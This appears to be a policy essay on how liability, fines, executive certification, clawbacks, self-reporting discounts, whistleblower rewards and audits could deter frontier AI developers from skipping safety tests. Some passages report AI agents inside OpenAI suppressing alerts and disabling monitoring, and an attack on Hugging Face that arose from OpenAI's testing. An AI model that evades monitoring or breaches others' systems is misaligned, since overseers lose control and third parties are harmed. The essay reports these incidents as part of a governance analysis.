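In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. He argues that when an AI system causes a smaller accident, courts should add punitive damages that reflect the uninsurable risk the developer took, meaning the risk of harm too large for anyone to compensate.

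In the example, the developer could pay for $100 billion of the $500 billion in harm. Other people would bear the remaining $400 billion, which at a 1% chance is an expected loss of $4 billion. Suppose the same flaw in the model also has a 20% chance of causing a minor accident with $50 million in damage. If a court added $20 billion to the damages for that accident, the developer would expect to pay an extra $4 billion, and skipping the precaution would no longer save it money.

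| Arrangement | Expected cost of skipping the $2 billion precaution | Does the developer take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $1 billion | No |
| Liability and $16 billion of insurance | $1.16 billion | No |
| Liability and a $5 billion penalty for skipping it, with a one-in-four chance of punishment | $2.25 billion | Yes |
| Liability and Weil's punitive damages | $5.01 billion | Yes |

Weil's method doesn't need a regulator to choose the precaution, which is its main advantage over a safety rule. But it depends on minor accidents having the same causes as catastrophes. If a cheap fix would prevent the minor accident but leave the larger risk in place, the developer could use it to avoid the punitive damages. The developer would also pay no punitive damages for a flaw that caused no minor accidents.

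The awards would also be hard to defend in court. In the example, the punitive damages are 400 times the compensation, while the Supreme Court has suggested a limit of less than ten times. Judges usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and a developer may not have acted maliciously or recklessly. Most of the award would depend on the disputed 1% figure.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, considers tort liability, the law of compensation for wrongs, inadequate as the way to govern frontier AI during the transition to much more capable systems, though he doesn't reject it. He would let developers opt in to oversight by government-licensed private bodies. These bodies would certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers'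 misuse of a model.

Tort law may be too slow to deter developers. Ball estimates that an expensive capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. A lawsuit over a serious accident can easily last five years, so the final ruling might concern a model that hobbyists could by then reproduce. But courts can demand more than an industry's usual practice. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner negligent for not having a working radio, although most tugs had none. By the same reasoning, a developer that skips a safeguard could be found negligent even if all its competitors skip it too.

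The judgment-proof problem also weakens Ball's proposal, because protection from liability is worth only what the developer would otherwise expect to pay. If the private body required the $2 billion precaution, a developer facing $1 billion in expected liability would do better to stay out, unless certification also brought in customers or cheaper insurance. Ball's protection also would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because it covers misuse by customers, and OpenAI's own tests caused the attack.

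### Who pays a company's fine?

A developer that can afford a large fine might still ignore it, because shareholders bear most of the cost through a lower share price, and the people who decide to skip a test may bear very little. OpenAI's shareholders include a charity, the OpenAI Foundation.

Suppose an executive will receive a $5 million bonus if a model launches on time, and owns 0.05% of the company's shares. An early release would bring the company $400 million, but a one-in-four chance of a $1.6 billion fine cancels that gain. The executive's share of the gain and her expected share of the fine are both $200,000, so they cancel too, but she still receives the $5 million bonus if the model launches on time. If she sells her shares before the state discovers the violation, other investors pay her part of the fine.

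The penalties in the state AI laws don't address this. The New York State Senate's text, for example, has no separate penalty for the managers who made the decision.

### Officers who sign for safety

RAISE Act 2.0 would make a senior officer certify a developer's filings, PYMNTS reports. The bill was still in the Senate Rules Committee on 2 November 2026, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*. A broader plan from Representative Pramila Jayapal would have executives sign safety certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury, and would give each company an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board. The plan is a framework and not yet a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

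The idea comes from financial regulation. Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required chief executives and chief financial officers of companies listed in the United States to certify their companies' accounts. An executive who willfully signs a false certification can be fined up to $5 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years.

Investors' reactions to the first certifications were mixed. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that share prices on average barely moved when executives certified their financial statements. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found that bank shares rose. Banks' accounts are unusually hard for outsiders to read, which may explain the difference. Frontier developers are also opaque, so certification could be worth more for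 them than for an ordinary manufacturer. Neither study measures whether executives behaved better.

Prosecutors have found it hard to convict executives of false certification. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face the charge. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty and testified against him. Individuals, like companies, can also be judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay what a court orders. A civil court later ordered Scrushy to pay shareholders almost $2.9 billion, far more than he had.

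New York's financial regulator requires companies to certify that they comply with its cybersecurity rules. In 2022 it fined the cruise company Carnival $5 million, partly because three years of its certifications were wrong. No officer paid any of the fine. If RAISE Act 2.0 worked the same way, its signature requirement would expose the company to another violation but create little personal risk for whoever signed.

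How well certification works also depends on what the officer has to certify. Financial accounts follow detailed standards, but safe test environments have no equivalent. An executive who certifies that "risks are adequately managed" can nearly always say she believed it. She would find it much harder to excuse a false statement that an eight-week test began on 3 March and finished on 28 April. RAISE Act 2.0 would also require state-licensed examiners to assess developers' safety practices, which would give officers something more definite to check before they signed.

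### Taking back pay

A clawback lets a company or regulator recover pay that an executive has already received. Like disgorgement, it leaves part of the incentive in place unless every violation is caught. If the company takes back the $5 million bonus in one case out of four, the executive still expects to keep $3.75 million of it. To remove the whole incentive, she would have to lose $20 million when caught.

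Paying the bonus later could work better. If the company held the money until an outside examiner had checked the test records, the executive would have little chance of collecting it after an obvious violation. The delay would help less with problems that take years to appear, such as a stolen model.

Evidence from finance suggests that clawbacks improve the conduct they target but can worsen other conduct. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2012) found in *The Effects of Firm-Initiated Clawback Provisions on Earnings Quality and Auditor Behavior* that companies corrected their accounts less often after voluntarily adopting clawbacks. But a 2015 study by the same team found that managers switched to ways of raising reported profits that clawbacks don't cover, such as cutting research spending. Similarly, if an AI developer's executives could lose pay for a late safety report, the developer might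 report on time but test less thoroughly.

Since 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to recover executive bonuses based on accounts they later corrected, even if the executive did nothing wrong. The rule wouldn't cover bonuses earned by releasing a model early, because the revenue would be real and the accounts accurate. A legislature would need a different trigger, such as a court's finding that the company broke its safety framework.

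Boards can go further when they want to. After Wells Fargo's staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the bank's board took back or cancelled about $69 million of chief executive John Stumpf's pay. It did so only after the scandal became public, when the sales targets behind it had been in place for years.

### Personal fines and prison

Britain has applied personal liability across its banks since 2016. Each senior manager has a written list of responsibilities, and regulators can fine a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. When TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022 and its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023. Abarca's fine is probably the closest precedent for an AI safety case, because the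 regulator penalized one person for not checking that a complicated system was ready.

In a 2020 review by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the Senior Managers and Certification Regime had improved individual behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the firms were describing themselves to their own regulator. The regime's written lists of each manager's responsibilities may matter more than its fines, since a manager can't easily claim that a failed test was someone else's job.

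Companies can shield their managers from personal liability by paying it for them or buying them insurance. In *Outside Director Liability*, Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006) found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or settlements from their own pockets. A law that fined AI executives would have to forbid the company from reimbursing them, as the 2023 clawback rule does.

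A company cannot serve a prison sentence for its executives, and the threat of prison deters people regardless of their wealth. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that companion bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause the training of systems above 10^25 operations until a federal review process exists, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. Both bills are in committee.

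Prosecutors would still have to prove what a particular person knew and decided. In the Boeing case they charged a technical pilot, not an executive. The pilot had dealt with the regulator, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Decisions at a frontier developer pass through researchers, security staff and product managers, so the person whose messages are most incriminating may not be the one who set the launch date. Requiring developers to name in advance the officer who approves each release would reduce this problem. It would also make the officer's job harder to fill, and careful people might be more likely than reckless ones to turn it down.

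## Do heavy penalties uncover violations or hide them?

Fines, clawbacks and prison terms deter only if someone finds the violation, and at a frontier developer most of the evidence is inside the company. Hugging Face noticed the July 2026 attack because it was the victim, but skipped tests and insecure servers usually have no victim to report them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on publicly available information and products. Some serious breaches also leave few traces. An employee could switch off a safety feature or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

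Sometimes the developer itself doesn't know about violations. The Associated Press reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The state also says it doesn't know the true extent of OpenAI's violations because the company hasn't been open about them, and the figure of more than 80 losses of control came from OpenAI.

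*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a bargain. Because companies hold much of the expertise, the law relies on them to manage risks and disclose their evidence, which public bodies then check. The report warns that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

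### How a larger penalty can lower the chance of detection

The condition F ≥ G/p treats the detection probability p as fixed, but a developer can change it. Suppose a company loses $100 million if the state catches it in a violation, including any gain it has to give up, and the chance of being caught is one in five. The expected penalty is $20 million. The legislature then raises the loss to $400 million, and the company responds by running fewer tests and putting less in writing. If the chance of being caught falls to one in 25, the expected penalty drops to $16 million, and neither the company nor the state learns what the skipped tests would have shown.

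The law professor Jennifer Arlen described a related problem in 1994. A company that monitors its staff prevents some violations but creates evidence of the others. Suppose a developer without monitoring commits ten such violations a year, each with a one-in-five chance of being caught and a $100 million penalty if it is. Its expected penalties are $200 million. Monitoring would prevent one of the ten violations but raise the chance of detection for the other nine to three in five. The developer's expected penalties would then rise by $340 million, to $540 million.

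The state could fix this by capping the penalty at about $37 million per violation for companies that monitor. Their total expected penalties would then be no higher than before. Each violation would still have an expected cost of about $22 million, so deterrence wouldn't weaken.

Punishing companies for destroying records helps less, because they can avoid creating them. The text of SB 53 in AGORA requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the unredacted version for five years, but it sets no similar retention period for test logs or internal messages.

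### What a company should pay for reporting itself

Suppose a company that hides a violation has a one-in-five chance of a $100 million penalty, so it expects to lose $20 million. It will report the violation only if reporting costs less than that. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that the state can therefore get companies to report by charging those that do slightly less than they would expect to lose by staying silent. If the state charges them $19 million, deterrence hardly changes, because a company deciding whether to break the rule expects to lose $19 million instead of $20 million. The state saves the cost of finding these violations, and the company pays a certain sum instead of risking $100 million.

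The discount has a lower limit too. Let R be what a company pays when it reports. It reports if R is less than pF, the expected penalty for silence. But breaking the rule and then reporting is profitable if R is less than the gain, G. A discount that produces reports without rewarding violations must therefore satisfy

G ≤ R < pF.

If a company gains $15 million by breaking the rule, any price between $15 million and $20 million for a reported violation works. At $5 million, the company could break the rule, report it and come out $10 million ahead. If the state also forgave the gain, the company would keep all $15 million.

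A discount for reporting a violation can't make up for a penalty that was too small to deter it. Halden gained $40 million and would report only if doing so cost less than $20 million, so it would keep more than half its gain. Before a discount could work, the state would have to raise the penalty for not reporting above $200 million or find more violations.

The offer also has to expire. If a company could wait until investigators were about to find the violation and still pay $19 million, it would pay in only one case out of five, and its expected cost would be $3.8 million.

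The EPA's audit policy, which dates from 1995, follows most of this logic. The agency can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own systematic audits, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it promptly. It can still recover the economic benefit, so the company doesn't profit from breaking the rule.

### Evidence from cartels and aviation

Cartels, in which competitors secretly agree on prices, are hard to detect from outside, as are skipped safety tests. Until 1993, about one company a year asked the US Justice Department for leniency. That year the department began guaranteeing immunity from prosecution to the first company to report a cartel before an investigation began, and applications rose to more than one a month. In the 1999 vitamins case, Rhône-Poulenc paid no criminal fine because it had cooperated first, while Hoffmann-La Roche paid $500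 million and BASF paid $225 million.

Leniency applications could rise because the policy exposed more cartels or because there were more cartels to expose. Nathan Miller (2009) found that cartel discoveries jumped after the change and later fell below their old level, as one would expect if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. He estimated that detection rose by about 60% and the formation of new cartels fell by about 60%. Both figures are model estimates, because nobody can count undiscovered cartels.

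Immunity didn't let the companies keep their gains. They still had to compensate customers, although since 2004 a cooperating company may have to pay only the customers' actual losses instead of three times that amount.

Leniency would probably work less well on an AI developer acting alone. Each member of a cartel fears that another will report first, but no competitor took part in Halden's early release. The company's own employees could be the ones who report first. Angelucci and Han, economists who compare leniency for companies and for employees, note that corporate schemes often protect the staff involved too, and that separate schemes for employees are rare. If an engineer could win protection by reporting before the company did, executives would have a reason to report sooner.

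Aviation regulators reduce or waive penalties for people who report themselves, mainly to learn about mistakes. The FAA normally doesn't fine a pilot or suspend a licence over an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days to a system that NASA runs. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names from the reports. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. Pilots, controllers and others have sent in about two million reports since 1976.

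In 2001 Denmark passed a law that protected people who reported aviation incidents but kept penalties for those who didn't. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. This shows that fear of punishment had kept people quiet, though it doesn't show how much safer flying became. Controllers also gain nothing from their mistakes, whereas a developer that made $400 million by skipping a test would need a stronger reason to report than a promise of confidentiality.

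### Paying employees to report

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. These awards show that the SEC receives useful tips, but some of those people might have come forward without the money.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) provides better evidence from 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where they can often claim a share of what the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Of the employees the study could name, 82% said they had lost their job, left under pressure or lost responsibilities after speaking up.

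When whistleblowers are paid a share of the penalty, a small penalty gives them a small reward. At the SEC's top rate of 30%, a $1 million fine under SB 53 would earn an AI engineer $300,000, which may not tempt someone who holds $5 million in company stock. The same percentage of Halden's $40 million gain would be $12 million. But a reward that large might lead an employee to wait for the violation to grow before reporting it. The state could counter this by paying a higher percentage for early tips.

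### What the frontier AI laws do for people who report

SB 53 makes reporting less damaging by exempting incident reports from California's public records law, but it doesn't promise developers a lower penalty for reporting. Suppose a report would lead the state to claim $50 million in disgorgement under the unfair-competition law. If the developer stays silent and the chance of detection is one in five, it expects to lose a fifth of the $50 million plus a fifth of the $1 million fine for not reporting. That comes to $10.2 million, compared with $50 million if it reports. Without a discount for reporting, the fine for not reporting would have to be at least $200 million to remove the advantage of staying silent.

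Many serious incidents don't trigger the duty to report. California said the attack on Hugging Face fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The 15-day deadline is also weak because it runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, and Gray and Noveroske, lawyers who advise companies on the law, list "discover" among its undefined terms. A developer that never reads its test logs could say it had discovered nothing, and a larger fine for late reports would give it more reason not to read them.

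After the attack, OpenAI proposed a partial remedy. It asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential data, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Failing to monitor would then be a violation too, but the duty to report would also have to cover what the monitoring found.

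Employees get more protection than companies do. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who report violations or catastrophic dangers, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. However, these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A Halden sales manager who knew that testing was unfinished would have to rely on other laws.

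Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* argues that workers will stay silent because SB 53 gives them no way to recover what they lose by speaking up. That may be too strong, since Gray and Noveroske note that SB 53's remedies add to those in other California laws, and the state's general whistleblower law allows damages. Still, compensation at best restores what an employee lost.

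On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged workers to report dangerous or unlawful conduct in AI development (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*) and offered them a confidential portal. According to Mondaq, the laws she could already use include the state's data-security law and the federal law against hacking. From January, her new enforcement unit will also be able to use the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. The unit will have technical experts to help with investigations (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*).

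The portal lowers the risk of reporting but offers no reward. Tips could still be valuable, because New York can seek disgorgement for persistent fraud or illegality, as it did against Donald Trump. An engineer's evidence of repeated false safety claims could cost a developer far more than the RAISE Act's $1 million penalty.

### Can a company buy immunity with an audit?

Audits can find violations that nobody reports. If they raised the chance of detection from one in five to one in two, the penalty needed to deter a violation would fall from five times the gain to twice the gain. To reduce opposition to SB 53, California dropped a plan to require independent audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Illinois will require them from 2028.

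Current audits probably can't do much to improve detection when a company is determined to hide something. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Only the highest would rule out serious deception, and the top two aren't yet feasible. The paper suggests bounties for whistleblowers as one way to learn what a company has left out.

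Auditors also need protection. A small audit firm might refuse to examine the riskiest models if a developer could sue it over a critical report that lowered the share price. Independent researchers fear that a company will close their accounts for testing its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour, which would legally protect auditors and researchers who act in good faith. Anyone who misused sensitive information or broke other laws would lose that protection.

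Unlike this safe harbour, other proposals would shield developers that submit to audits or certification. Critics object, with reason, that companies could then buy immunity. If a $2 million audit removed an expected penalty of $20 million, a developer would pay for it and look for the least demanding auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad shield in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for a shield is strongest where customers deliberately misuse a model in ways that even the best safeguards couldn't have prevented.

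Southwest Airlines nearly avoided a fine by disclosing its violation. In March 2007 the airline told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 aircraft. The FAA's voluntary disclosure programme protected airlines from fines if they stopped the violation, but an FAA supervisor let Southwest fly the aircraft on more than 1,400 further flights. Two FAA inspectors told Congress. The FAA then proposed a $10.2 million fine, and Southwest agreed to pay $7.5 million.

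A state should therefore limit the penalty discount for disclosure. It could grant the discount only for the violation that a developer discloses, withdraw it if the violation continues, and refuse it to repeat offenders. As long as the developer also gives up its gain from the violation, it benefits very little from the discount. Protection from penalties for future conduct lacks these safeguards, because nobody yet knows what conduct it will cover.

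### Judgments that outlast the model

California sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face, which is fast for a case of this size, but the ruling may take much longer. The state sued Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh under the same unfair-competition law in May 2016. It won at trial in January 2020, and the appeals court upheld most of the award in April 2022. At that pace, an appeals court would rule on the OpenAI case in late 2032.

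OpenAI released GPT-5.1 about three months after GPT-5. At that rate, it would release about 25 generations of models between the attack and the ruling. Even if each model lasted two years, it would release three. By then, an order to suspend or fix the original model would be pointless, although an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could still matter.

Delayed penalties also make it harder to get companies to report themselves. At a 10% discount rate, a $100 million penalty paid in six years costs a company only $56 million in today's money. If the chance of punishment is one in five, the expected cost of staying silent falls from $20 million to about $11 million. A company that gained $15 million from a violation would then no longer pay $19 million to report it, and the state could get it to report only by letting it keep part of the gain. The state could bring the expected cost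 of silence back to $20 million by charging interest on the whole penalty from the day of the violation, at the company's own rate of return.
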